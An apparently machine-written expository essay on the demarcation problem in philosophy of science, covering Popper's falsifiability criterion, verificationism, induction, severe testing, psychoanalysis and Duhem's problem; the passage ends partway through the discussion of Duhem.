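# The demarcation problem: attempts to separate science from non-science

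## What is the demarcation problem, and what would solve it?

The demarcation problem is the question of what, if anything, separates science from everything else. Philosophers of science have looked for a demarcation criterion, a test for whether a statement, a theory or a whole field is scientific. Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher, introduced the name in German in 1933, as the *Abgrenzungsproblem*, but Plato and Aristotle had already asked how real knowledge differs from its imitations. Popper's own answer addressed difficulties that earlier answers had left unresolved.

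Separating science from non-science is harder than separating true claims from false ones, as two mistakes show. A palaeontologist mistakes a thigh bone from an Early Jurassic dinosaur for a mammal's. A creationist, who rejects evolution in favour of divine creation, believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), which gives both examples, the difference lies in how each person responds to criticism. The palaeontologist will very probably change her mind if her colleagues give her strong enough reasons, whereas the typical creationist avoids damaging arguments with ready-made evasions. Some philosophers would drop the word "pseudoscience" and simply call creationism false. If this difference is real, the word is worth keeping, because evidence can correct the palaeontologist's mistake but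 will usually leave the creationist's unchanged. The contrast holds only for typical cases, since some palaeontologists are stubborn, and the same entry concedes that established science has some of the faults that mark pseudoscience.

People outside philosophy have to make such judgements too. Schools decide whether creationism belongs in biology lessons, and courts decide which expert witnesses to hear. Health services and insurers decide which treatments to pay for. Social insurance partly covers homeopathy in Germany but not in Hungary (Bárdos and Tuboly, *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, 2025). Funders can go wrong quickly. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, and funders offered millions of dollars to the University of Utah, where the two worked. Within weeks other laboratories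 had failed to reproduce the result, and the money stopped. The funders needed only the failed replications to make that decision, not a definition of science, as critics of the search for a definition later emphasized.

### Several problems under one name

Writers on demarcation have tried to separate science from several different things. One is metaphysics, meaning claims about the ultimate nature of reality that no experience could settle. Another is pseudoscience, a doctrine that its supporters present as reliable knowledge though it lacks the support this would need. Working scientists worry more about bad science, which is faulty work inside a scientific field by people who defend no deviant doctrine. Science can also be distinguished from other ways of finding things out, such as a detective's or a car mechanic's, which can be reliable without being science in the usual sense. Popper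 described the problem differently at different times. In 1933 he described it as one of telling empirical science from metaphysics and did not mention pseudoscience, but in a 1957 lecture he said that his aim, as early as 1919, had been to tell science from pseudoscience. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* concludes that these are distinct questions and that no single criterion will suit them all.

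Non-science is the broadest of the terms. It includes art, law, religion and metaphysics as well as astrology, and most of it doesn't claim to be science. In 1996 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used three imaginary biochemists to distinguish pseudoscience from bad science. The first concludes from an experiment that a certain protein is essential to muscle contraction, but her colleagues agree that she made an experimental error. The second runs one sloppy experiment after another and interprets them all as showing that the protein has a role other scientists do not accept. The third is just as sloppy, but her experiments cover different topics and she promotes no theory of her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience, common usage applies the term only to the second biochemist's work, because only she promotes a doctrine. This also explains why people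 seldom call career fraud pseudoscience. A fraudster usually wants her invented data to agree with accepted theory so that she avoids scrutiny.

Hansson's broader definition therefore has two parts. A claim is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and if it belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to give the impression that it is the most reliable knowledge on its subject. An error about the structure of DNA in a chemistry textbook is not pseudoscientific, because it isn't part of such a doctrine. Nor is a correct description of DNA in a creationist book, because the description is scientific. The definition does cover a preacher's denial that humans share ancestors with other primates, even if he distrusts science altogether and never claims to be doing it. How much sloppy work adds up to a doctrine is a matter of degree, and Bárdos and Tuboly doubt that there is a strict line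 between pseudoscience and bad science. The larger gap is that the definition doesn't explain what makes a claim "not scientific", which a demarcation criterion would have to do.

What counts as science depends partly on the language. English speakers mostly use the word for the natural sciences and fields that resemble them, which includes economics and sociology but usually excludes history and literary studies. The German *Wissenschaft* covers every academic discipline, including the humanities. Holocaust deniers misrepresent the historical record in much the way that creationists misrepresent nature, but if history is not a science, as in the narrow English usage, it is awkward to call Holocaust denial a pseudoscience. Hansson prefers the broad sense for this reason. A criterion based on physics, with its experiments and measured predictions, may not apply to all the disciplines that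 the broad sense includes.

### What a solution would have to do

People use the word "science" both to describe and to praise. A definition could record which activities English speakers call science, much of which is due to historical accident, or it could say which activities deserve the name. Most philosophers have wanted the second kind of definition, but they cannot ignore the first. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), the American philosopher Larry Laudan urged philosophers to give up the search for a criterion and set out what a successful one would have to achieve. It must agree with our clear cases, so a test that excluded most of physics and chemistry would fail. It must also identify a difference in epistemic warrant, the support that evidence and reasoning give to a claim, rather than an unimportant difference such as salary. And it must be precise enough for us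 to tell what passes.

Laudan also asked for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to belong to a category, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself to make it belong. For example, straight sides are necessary for a triangle but not sufficient, since squares have them too. Being a closed figure with three equal straight sides is sufficient but not necessary, because many triangles have unequal sides. Being a closed flat figure with exactly three straight sides is both necessary and sufficient, so it separates triangles from all other shapes.

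Proposed tests for science rarely work so well. The textbook chapter *Science and Non-Science* considers the requirement that a theory explain, by and large, the known facts of its domain. The phrase "by and large" allows for good theories with gaps, such as evolution by natural selection, which the chapter says does not yet explain the Cambrian explosion, a relatively sudden diversification of animal life about 500 million years ago. The chapter treats the requirement as necessary, but it cannot be sufficient, because astrology easily meets it. Astrologers describe people born under Taurus as persistent, but a trained astrologer can also explain a Taurus who gives up at the first obstacle.

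Laudan pointed out that with only a necessary condition for being a science, we can rule things out but never rule anything in. With only a sufficient condition, we couldn't rule out even astrology, since it might fail the condition and still be a science. When he wrote, several American states had recently passed laws requiring schools to teach "creation science" beside evolution. Opponents wanted to say both that evolution is science and that creation science is not, which takes both kinds of condition. A school board that only wants to keep creation science out, however, can manage with one good necessary condition that creation science fails. Requiring both kinds may also be too strict for the subject. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, definitions of this sort work in geometry but not for anything as complex as science.

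### From certain knowledge to method

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a true physician from a false one, and concludes that only another physician could. But quacks also claim to be experts, and a person who has yet to learn medicine cannot know whose school to join. Much of the appeal of a demarcation criterion is that outsiders could use it to tell real experts from false ones without being experts themselves.

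Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* gave one of the earliest systematic accounts of scientific knowledge. He held that we have scientific knowledge of a fact when we know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. We get this knowledge by demonstration, a deduction from premises that are true, need no proof of their own, and give the cause of the conclusion. The resulting conviction "must be unshakable". Laudan finds two criteria here, certainty to separate science from opinion and a grasp of causes to separate it from craft. A shipbuilder, for example, knows that sealed wood floats but doesn't need to know why. Mathematical astronomers from about Ptolemy's time onward, who look to a modern reader like the most scientific people of their age, did not meet Aristotle's standard. They built hypothetical models of the planets' motions and checked the predictions against the sky, which gave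 them neither causes nor certainty. Until the start of the seventeenth century, the prevailing view was that their subject was not a science.

Galileo and Newton dropped the demand for causes. Galileo claimed to know little or nothing about why bodies fall, and Newton described how gravity acts while admitting that he did not know what produces it. Both still claimed certainty for their results. In the nineteenth century, that claim gave way to fallibilism, the view that even our best-supported beliefs may be wrong. Laudan dates the change to about the middle of the century, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that fallibilism goes back at least to the sceptics of the New Academy in ancient Greece. Both can be right, since an idea can exist long before it is widely accepted. Once most thinkers accepted fallibilism, scientific belief became a kind of opinion, though perhaps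 a far better supported kind, and certainty could no longer distinguish it from other opinions.

Auguste Comte, Ernst Mach and others replaced certainty with method as the mark of science. They argued that scientists might err, but had a better way of testing claims than anyone else and would eventually find their errors by using it. Defenders of this view had to show that the sciences share a method and that it is better than its rivals, but they could not agree on what the method was. John Herschel and John Stuart Mill looked to rules of inductive reasoning, which leads from observed cases to general conclusions. William Whewell and Charles Sanders Peirce thought the decisive test of a theory was whether it made surprising predictions that came true. Rules such as "avoid ad hoc hypotheses", which forbids rescuing a theory with changes that yield nothing new to test, were also too vague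 for anyone to tell when a scientist had broken them.

### Induction and the verification criterion

The appeal to induction had a deeper problem, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume had already identified in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). Part of the problem is that a universal law, such as "arsenic is poisonous", covers an unlimited number of cases, while any series of observations is finite. The next case may always contradict the law, so no number of observations can logically prove it.

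Hume's own argument threatens even the modest expectation that the next loaf of bread will nourish us as earlier loaves did. That expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning that might support this principle. Demonstration, as in geometry, establishes only what we cannot deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Reasoning from experience would infer that nature will go on being uniform because it has been uniform so far. But that inference already relies on the Uniformity Principle, so the argument is circular. Claiming only that nature will probably stay uniform does not help, because on Hume's account every probable argument about the unobserved makes the same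 assumption.

Hume attributed our expectation that bread will nourish us to custom, a habit formed by repetition, though he did not advise anyone to give it up. Philosophers still dispute how much he proved, and some hold that induction has a weaker kind of justification that his argument does not refute. Bertrand Russell thought that without a solution to the problem of induction "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". If induction distinguishes the astronomer from the astrologer, and induction rests on habit, then a solution to the demarcation problem still has to show why the astronomer's habits are better.

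In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists around Moritz Schlick, proposed that a statement about the world is meaningful only if experience could in principle verify it. Rudolf Carnap (1932), in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*, illustrated this with an invented word. Suppose someone tells us that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but that no observable sign will ever show which. We would conclude that the word means nothing, whatever images the speaker connects with it. Carnap thought metaphysics was full of such words, and of sentences that look grammatical but break the rules of logic. He accused Martin Heidegger of gross logical errors, citing the sentence "The Nothing itself nothings", which treats "nothing" as the name of a thing. We can understand a fairy tale and know it is false,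 but Carnap thought Heidegger's sentence was meaningless and so could not be false.

The test here need only be possible in principle. In *The Elimination Of Metaphysics*, a chapter published in 1936, the English philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could then take anyone there to look, but everybody knew that looking would settle the question. He contrasted this with the metaphysician F. H. Bradley's remark that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could think of no observation that would count for or against Bradley's remark.

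The Circle aimed this criterion at metaphysics. It would be a poor test for pseudoscience, because we know what we would have to observe to verify that the Earth is flat. A more damaging problem was how it applied to science itself. If verifying a statement means establishing it conclusively, the problem of induction returns, and "arsenic is poisonous" becomes as meaningless as Bradley's remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* traces how the members divided over this from about 1931. Schlick treated laws as rules for forming statements about particular cases, which experience could verify. Carnap and the mathematician Hans Hahn preferred to loosen the criterion so that laws would count as meaningful in their own right.

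Ayer also loosened the criterion. On his version, a statement has factual meaning if, together with some other premises, it yields an observation report that those premises do not yield alone. This readmits scientific laws, but it also admits any other sentence. For example, "the Absolute evolves" passes when combined with the premise "if the Absolute evolves, this page is white", because the two together yield "this page is white" and the added premise alone does not. Ayer's 1946 revision had similar problems, and by 1950 Carl Hempel, who shared the Circle's general outlook, had concluded that it was "useless to continue to search" for a criterion built on deductive links to observation reports. Popper had long since set the question of meaning aside. He allowed that metaphysics might be meaningful, and required of a scientific theory only that some possible observation could contradict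 it.

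## What does Popper's criterion of falsifiability say?

No number of observations can prove a universal law, but one may be enough to contradict it, as a single white raven would contradict the claim that all ravens are black. Popper (1959) built his criterion on this difference. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version of a book published in Vienna in 1934, he proposed that a system of statements belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. He called such systems falsifiable. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it, but no possible weather contradicts "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow."

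A refutation follows a pattern called *modus tollens*. If a theory *t* implies a prediction *p*, and *p* turns out to be false, then *t* is false. If *p* turns out to be true, *t* may still be false, because false theories can have true consequences. A law usually yields a prediction only when combined with particular facts, which Popper called initial conditions. In his example, the law is that a thread breaks when it carries more than its tensile strength, and the initial conditions are that a particular thread has a strength of one pound and carries a weight of two pounds. Together they imply that the thread will break. If it holds, at least one of these premises is false, but we cannot tell from logic alone whether it is the law or one of the two measurements.

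Since *modus tollens* is deductive, Popper thought he could do without induction altogether. On his account, scientists guess laws rather than infer them from observations. They can arrive at a guess in any way, and they then deduce predictions from it and try to show that it is wrong. Hume's argument does not apply to any of these steps.

Popper offered the criterion as a proposal for a convention, and he admitted that value judgements had guided him. People who want final and certain truths from science will reject it, and he saw no way to prove them wrong. He could only show that his definition helped with problems such as Hume's. The objection that the criterion is not itself falsifiable is therefore weak, since he never presented it as a finding of empirical science. Unlike the Vienna Circle's criterion, his draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it".

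### Basic statements

Popper made the criterion exact by specifying which statements can contradict a theory. These "basic statements" report that an observable event is happening in a particular region of space and time, for example "There is a white raven in this cage now". A theory's potential falsifiers are all the possible basic statements that contradict it, whether true or false, and a theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. "All ravens are black" would therefore be falsifiable even if every raven were black.

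Basic statements must take the form "there is a such-and-such at this place" because conditional statements would be too easy to satisfy. The law "All swans are white" implies that if there is a swan at a given place, it is white. Most places contain no swans, so if such conditionals counted as tests, the law would pass almost everywhere, and so would the law "All swans are black". Popper distrusted confirmations for the same reason.

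A theory can be falsifiable without having been falsified, and Popper set a higher standard for falsification. A few stray reports against a theory are not enough, since observers make mistakes. Scientists should reject the theory only when they find an effect that others can reproduce, and when the hypothesis describing that effect has itself survived tests. This hypothesis can be as simple as "A family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo", which anyone can check and which would be enough to falsify "All ravens are black".

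But someone may still doubt the report from the zoo. We could check the feathers for bleach, then test the statement that the bleach test worked, and so on without end. Popper answered that investigators stop at statements they can easily agree on and decide to accept them for the time being. What they see may lead them to this decision, but in his view only other statements can prove a statement. He compared the procedure to a jury trial. The jury decides a question of fact under rules of procedure, the judge applies the law to the verdict, and a court may later quash the verdict if the jury broke the rules. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry it.

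Falsification is therefore not certain either. If scientists accept a false basic statement, they may reject a true theory, and Popper said that nobody can ever conclusively disprove a theory. The original contrast holds only conditionally. If we accept certain basic statements, they may contradict a law, but no number of them will ever imply it. This is enough for Popper's purposes, provided that people can agree on basic statements more easily than on theories. He conceded that science would end if people ever stopped agreeing on basic statements.

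### Degrees of falsifiability

Some theories are easier to refute than others. Popper illustrated this with claims about the orbits of the planets. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, one whose two axes are equal. Any observation that contradicts "All planetary orbits are ellipses" therefore also contradicts "All planetary orbits are circles", but an orbit that is a slightly elongated ellipse contradicts only the claim about circles. That claim has more potential falsifiers and so, in Popper's terms, a higher degree of falsifiability. It is also more informative about the planets. A theory can also be more falsifiable and informative because it covers more things, as "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" does compared with the same claim about planets alone.

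This comparison works only when one theory's potential falsifiers include all of the other's. It cannot rank "All planetary orbits are circles" against "All orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", because the first statement is more precise and the second more general. It also cannot rank a hypothesis that orbits are circles against one that they are parabolas. Counting potential falsifiers does not help, since every falsifiable theory has infinitely many.

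For such cases Popper asked how few measurements could contradict a theory. Suppose astronomers plot a planet's positions on a plane. The equation of a circle, *x*² + *y*² + *ax* + *by* + *c* = 0, has three adjustable numbers. We can therefore draw a circle through any three points that are not in a straight line, and only a fourth point can show that the orbit is not circular. A parabola has four adjustable numbers, so refuting that hypothesis takes a fifth point, and an ellipse has five, so refuting it takes a sixth. Popper suggested that Kepler, who discovered that the planets move in ellipses, owed part of his success to having started with circles. The data could clearly contradict that hypothesis, and Popper doubted that Kepler would have got anywhere if he had begun with a less testable one.

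Popper's criterion has the odd-sounding consequence that scientists should prefer improbable theories. "All planetary orbits are circles" implies that they are all ellipses, so before any observations are made, it cannot be the more probable of the two claims. Someone who wanted only to be right would choose the claim about ellipses, or the even safer claim that orbits have some shape. Popper thought that palmists and soothsayers do much the same, making predictions that often come true because they are so vague.

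### Corroboration

Popper called a theory corroborated when it had survived attempts to refute it. In his view, the degree of corroboration depends much more on how severe the tests are than on how many observations favour the theory. He compared "All crows are black" with the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. People have seen black crows far more often than physicists have measured the charge, but Popper judged Millikan's hypothesis better corroborated. Millikan gave the value as 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, with a margin of about one part in a thousand, so almost any other result would have contradicted it.

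Physicists now put the charge at about 4.803 in the same units, well outside Millikan's margin, because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. A well-corroborated hypothesis can therefore be false, as Popper always said. Corroboration is a record of how a theory has performed up to a certain date, and Popper denied that it was the probability that the theory is true.

Popper did not fully resolve Hume's problem of induction. If corroboration describes only a theory's past performance, it is unclear why an engineer should rely on the best-corroborated theory when she designs a bridge. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that Popper needed induction to get from a good record to a reasonable expectation. Popper admitted to a "metaphysical faith" that the world contains regularities, and said that practical action was hardly conceivable without it, but he declined to argue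 for it. His account explains how an astronomer's treatment of her theories can differ from an astrologer's, but not why the astronomer's record gives us a reason to trust her next prediction.

### Rules against evasion

Popper explained in 1934 why falsifiability requires more than a logical check of whether any possible observation contradicts a theory, though it is often presented as only that. Anyone who wants to keep a theory can add an auxiliary hypothesis to explain away a failure, change a definition, call the experimenter unreliable, or say that a cleverer theorist will one day reconcile the result with the theory. Some philosophers of his day held, for example, that the melting point of lead was part of the definition of "lead". By that definition, a sample that melted at another temperature was not lead, so no experiment could count against the law that lead melts at that point.

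Popper called these moves conventionalist stratagems, after the school of philosophers who treated laws of nature as conventions. He conceded that their position was consistent, and that we cannot tell from the logical form of a system whether it is empirical, because its supporters may treat the same sentences either as claims about the world or as disguised definitions. To exclude the stratagems, he added rules about how scientists should behave. These rules are conventions that define science, as the rules of chess define chess.

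Popper described science as a game without end, in which a person who decides that some scientific statement needs no more testing "retires from the game". Scientists may not drop a hypothesis that has survived tests unless they have a good reason, such as a refutation or a more testable replacement. They may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable, though Popper allowed harmless exceptions, such as the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake. If they change a definition, they must treat the result as a new system and test it again. They must accept an experiment that others can check or answer it with counter-experiments, and they may ignore promises that someone will explain the result later. The supreme rule, which governs the others, is that no rule of scientific procedure may protect any statement from falsification.

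On this view, a theory can be scientific even if some of its defenders are not behaving scientifically. Popper's example was classical mechanics. The theory is clearly scientific, but a physicist who thinks it his duty to defend it until someone conclusively disproves it has the opposite of a scientific attitude. Since conclusive disproof is impossible, he will defend it forever.

Popper's emphasis changed over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pseudoscience, he said in 1989, in what seems to be his last statement on the subject, that falsifiability concerns only the logical structure of sentences. We can reconcile this with the earlier book if we use "falsifiable" only for the logical condition and treat the rules as a further requirement on people. But then we cannot tell from falsifiability alone whether a person or a movement is doing science.

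### Freud, Adler and Marx

In *Science*, a lecture given in Cambridge in 1953, Popper (1957) traced his criterion to his student days in Vienna. Around 1919 many of his friends admired Marx's theory of history, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's rival psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper worked for a time with Adler in clinics for children in poor districts. He once described a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained it by inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

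Popper objected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory and then counted it as evidence for the theory. To show how easily this can happen, Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation, redirecting a forbidden impulse to a worthy end. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. In Popper's view, both theories could accommodate every human behaviour he could think of. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, could have been refuted when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

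The example does not by itself show that Freud's and Adler's theories are untestable, because a testable theory can also be compatible with opposite outcomes. Newton's mechanics is compatible with both a ball that rises and a ball that falls, since the balls may have started with different velocities. It is testable because physicists can measure the starting velocity separately and then predict the path. Popper's charge against Freud and Adler therefore has to be that nobody could identify repression or inferiority feelings independently of the behaviour they were meant to explain.

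Popper's case against Marxism was different, because he thought Marx's theory had once been testable. Marx and Engels expected the workers' revolution to come where capitalism was most developed, as in Western Europe. In Bárdos and Tuboly's account, it came instead in Russia, where capitalism was much less advanced. According to Popper, Marx's followers then made the theory irrefutable by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed.

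Psychoanalysis and Marxism show why Popper needed both the logical condition and the rules. If psychoanalysis really is compatible with all behaviour, it fails the logical condition however analysts respond to criticism. Marx's original predictions satisfy that condition, so Popper can fault the later Marxists only by a rule that people must accept refutations.

### From metaphysics to pseudoscience

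In the Cambridge lecture Popper said that pseudoscience had been his target from the start, although his texts of the 1930s speak only of separating science from metaphysics, logic and mathematics. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, concludes that Popper changed what he used the criterion for. But his concern with pseudoscience was not wholly new. In the 1934 book he already remarked that psychoanalysts often give in to the temptation to use conventionalist stratagems. That is a milder charge than the lecture's claim that their theories were "simply non-testable", because a theory that no behaviour could contradict would not need stratagems to protect it.

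The change matters because Popper respected metaphysics. He pointed out that speculation about atoms had helped science long before anyone could test it, and he doubted that discovery was possible without faith in such ideas. Yet his criterion classes both ancient atomism and a soothsayer's vague prophecies as non-science. To call either one pseudoscience, we also need to know whether its supporters claim to have evidence that they lack.

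In 1974 Popper wrote that yesterday's metaphysical idea can become tomorrow's testable theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this is hard to square with his last statement of the criterion, since the logical form of a sentence does not change over time. Perhaps the best reading is that the idea becomes part of a new theory. For example, nineteenth-century chemists added assumptions about the weights and combinations of atoms to ancient atomism, and the enlarged theory made predictions that the original had not.

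In his most notorious verdict, Popper wrote in the 1970s that Darwinism was not a testable theory but "a metaphysical research program". He reasoned that natural selection is the claim that the fittest survive, which is true by definition if "the fittest" just means those that survive. Biologists and philosophers objected that he had misdescribed the theory, which had led to many predictions that scientists had tested in the field and in the laboratory. For example, biologists can predict that dark moths should survive better than pale ones on soot-blackened trees, and they would be wrong if birds ate just as many of the dark ones. In a lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, in 1977, Popper withdrew the charge and called natural selection testable, though difficult to test. By then creationists were already using his earlier remark, and Bárdos and Tuboly describe how they went on quoting it.

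Popper deserves credit for accepting criticism and retracting his claim, but his mistake shows that the criterion is harder to apply than it looks. Although he invented it, he misjudged one of the central theories of biology because he considered a slogan instead of the predictions that biologists derive from the theory.

### Claims that there is something somewhere

The statement "There are white ravens" is not falsifiable, because we cannot search the whole universe, past and future, to show that there are none. Popper therefore had to classify it as metaphysical, even though a single white raven would prove it true. This looks strange, because his criterion counts the law "All ravens are black" as scientific but not its denial, "Some raven is not black".

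Popper replied that scientists seldom make such claims in isolation. Chemists had reason to think that an element with atomic number 72 existed, because the periodic table had a gap for it. According to Popper, all attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Searchers then knew what to look for and found hafnium. The claim that the element exists "somewhere" ruled nothing out by itself, but as part of Bohr's theory it could add to what the theory ruled out.

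This describes hafnium well, but the reply shifts the question from single statements to whole systems, which brings back an old difficulty. Ayer's criterion of meaning had failed because it counted sentences such as "the Absolute evolves" as meaningful. If we join that sentence to Newton's laws, the combination is falsifiable, because any observation that refutes Newton refutes the combination too. Popper saw this and thought it harmless. He said that scientific theories may contain metaphysical parts and that no strict rule will remove them all, though we can drop such a part once we have separated it from the rest. His answer is adequate for judging whether a system as a whole can be tested, but it gives no general method for deciding which sentences belong in it.

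### Probability and severe tests

Claims about probability caused Popper more trouble. Suppose a coin said to be fair lands heads a hundred times in a row. Everyone would give up the hypothesis that it is fair, but the observation does not contradict it, because a fair coin will do this about once in 10³⁰ series of a hundred tosses. No finite run of tosses can strictly contradict a statement of probability. Since physics is full of such statements, Popper acknowledged that this seemed fatal to his approach.

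Popper also saw how people could abuse probability. If particles moved entirely at random and the universe lasted long enough, there would almost certainly be some period in which they happened to move as if gravity were pulling them. Someone could then "explain" gravity by saying that we live in such a period. They could explain any other regularity in the same way, and no observation would count against the explanation.

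Popper addressed both problems with a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. He allowed that the molecules of a gas might, by chance, briefly gather in one part of their container. But no physicist could make this happen again at will, so it would not count as a physical effect. If experimenters can reproduce a systematic departure from what a probability hypothesis leads them to expect, they should treat the hypothesis as false. A fair-coin hypothesis therefore becomes falsifiable through a decision about how to use it, because the logical condition is not enough here without methodological rules.

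The rule leaves open how improbable a result must be before we reject a hypothesis, and how much a hypothesis gains by surviving. The American philosopher Deborah Mayo gave a more exact answer in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work. For Mayo, a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed less well if the claim were false. Suppose I claim that a coin's chance of landing heads is below 60 per cent, and ten tosses give five heads. The data agree with my claim. But if the chance were really 60 per cent, ten tosses would give more than five heads only about 63 per cent of the time, so my claim could easily have passed even if it were false. Getting 50 heads in 100 tosses would be a much more severe test, because a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads would give more than 50 about 97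 per cent of the time.

Mayo replaced strict contradiction with a probability of detecting an error, which statisticians can often calculate. Unlike Popper, she held that passing a severe test gives us positive grounds for claiming that a particular error is absent. Her account of statistical evidence is better than Popper's, and it partly answers Salmon's question about the engineer. However, the calculation depends on assumptions that also need testing, for instance that one toss does not influence the next. In fields where nobody can say how often a method would go wrong, severity remains a matter of judgement.

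### Was Freud's theory really untestable?

Adolf Grünbaum, a German-American philosopher of science, argued in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that psychoanalysis is flawed, but not unfalsifiable as Popper had claimed. Freud held that repressed homosexual desire was a necessary cause of paranoia. If so, Grünbaum reasoned, paranoia should become rarer in societies that stop condemning homosexuality, because fewer people will need to repress such desires. If statistics showed no such decline, they would count against Freud's claim.

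Freud also recognized what would count as evidence against his theory. In 1915 he published a paper about a young woman who believed that a man was persecuting her, though his theory led him to expect a persecutor of her own sex. The title described the case as running counter to psychoanalytic theory. After a second conversation with the patient, Freud concluded that her original persecutor was an older woman at her workplace, and he kept the theory. Grünbaum could cite the paper as evidence that the theory has testable consequences, while a supporter of Popper could cite it as a typical example of rescuing a theory from contrary evidence.

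Popper had asked in a footnote to the 1957 lecture what responses from patients would convince analysts that psychoanalysis itself was wrong, and not just one diagnosis. He doubted that analysts had ever agreed on any. He also suspected that analysts influence what their patients tell them. Freud had conceded that most of the dreams used in an analysis might come from the analyst's suggestion, but he denied that this made the results less reliable. Grünbaum made suggestion central to his criticism and concluded that evidence from the consulting room could not support Freud's main claims.

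The two critics therefore agreed that the clinical evidence was poor. Grünbaum has the stronger argument on whether the theory was testable, at least for paranoia, because a claim that a cause is necessary rules out cases without that cause. Popper's lecture went too far in saying that no conceivable behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis. His 1934 remark that analysts tend to protect their theories with stratagems is easier to defend.

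### Refuted doctrines that remain falsifiable

Doctrines that evidence has refuted raise a similar problem. "The Earth is flat" has countless potential falsifiers, many of them true, so it easily satisfies the logical condition. If being falsifiable were sufficient for being scientific, the flat-Earth theory would be science. Laudan later emphasized such crank claims, and several other critics have pointed out that pseudosciences, including astrology, are more often refuted than irrefutable.

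The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Popper's 1974 reply to this criticism. He said that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters break the methodological rule that we must accept falsification. Flat-Earthers break this rule, as the later Marxists did. The reply is consistent with his 1934 book and deals with the example, but it removes much of what made a demarcation criterion attractive, because an outsider cannot apply it just by reading the theory. She has to know which tests people have carried out, whether the tests were fair and how the theory's supporters responded. She also has to know how soon a reasonable person should abandon a theory after its prediction fails, because scientists have sometimes kept such a theory and turned out to be right.

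## Can a failed prediction refute a theory?

In the early 1840s Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. Hardly any astronomers concluded that Newton was wrong. Urbain Le Verrier in France and, independently, John Couch Adams in England supposed instead that an unknown planet farther out was pulling Uranus off course, and they calculated where it would have to be. On 23 September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune less than a degree from the position Le Verrier had given them.

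Le Verrier later met a similar difficulty with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round the Sun, and it was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory implied, even after he allowed for the pull of the other known planets. He again proposed an unknown planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and called it Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it. In 1898 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at 41.24 ± 2.09 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1915 Albert Einstein proposed his general theory of relativity to replace Newton's theory, and it implied an extra advance of about 43 arcseconds per century without an extra planet.

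Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain why a known planet's orbit differed from Newtonian predictions. His work on Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune, but the planet he proposed to explain Mercury's orbit was never found, and general relativity later accounted for the discrepancy. If a failed prediction is enough to refute a theory, Le Verrier should have abandoned Newton's theory over Uranus, and he would have missed Neptune. If it is not enough, it is unclear what justified physicists in abandoning Newton's theory later.

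### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem analysed the logic of such cases in 1904–5, in work that became his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. He held that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. Newton's laws alone do not imply where Uranus will be on a given night. Gillies (1995) explains in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that astronomers also need auxiliary hypotheses, for instance that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far more massive than they are, and that there are no planets besides the known ones.

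Call the theory *T*, the auxiliary hypotheses taken together *A*, and the predicted observation *O*. The argument then runs:

- If *T* and *A* are both true, then *O* is true.
- *O* is false.
- Therefore *T* and *A* are not both true.

In symbols, (*T* ∧ *A*) → *O* and ¬*O* together imply ¬(*T* ∧ *A*), which is equivalent to ¬*T* ∨ ¬*A*. The theory, at least one auxiliary hypothesis, or both must be false. To conclude that *T* is false, we would have to know that every part of *A* is true. The arguments about Uranus and Mercury both have this form, but the mistake for Uranus was in *A*, which included the assumption that there were only seven planets, while the mistake for Mercury was in *T*.

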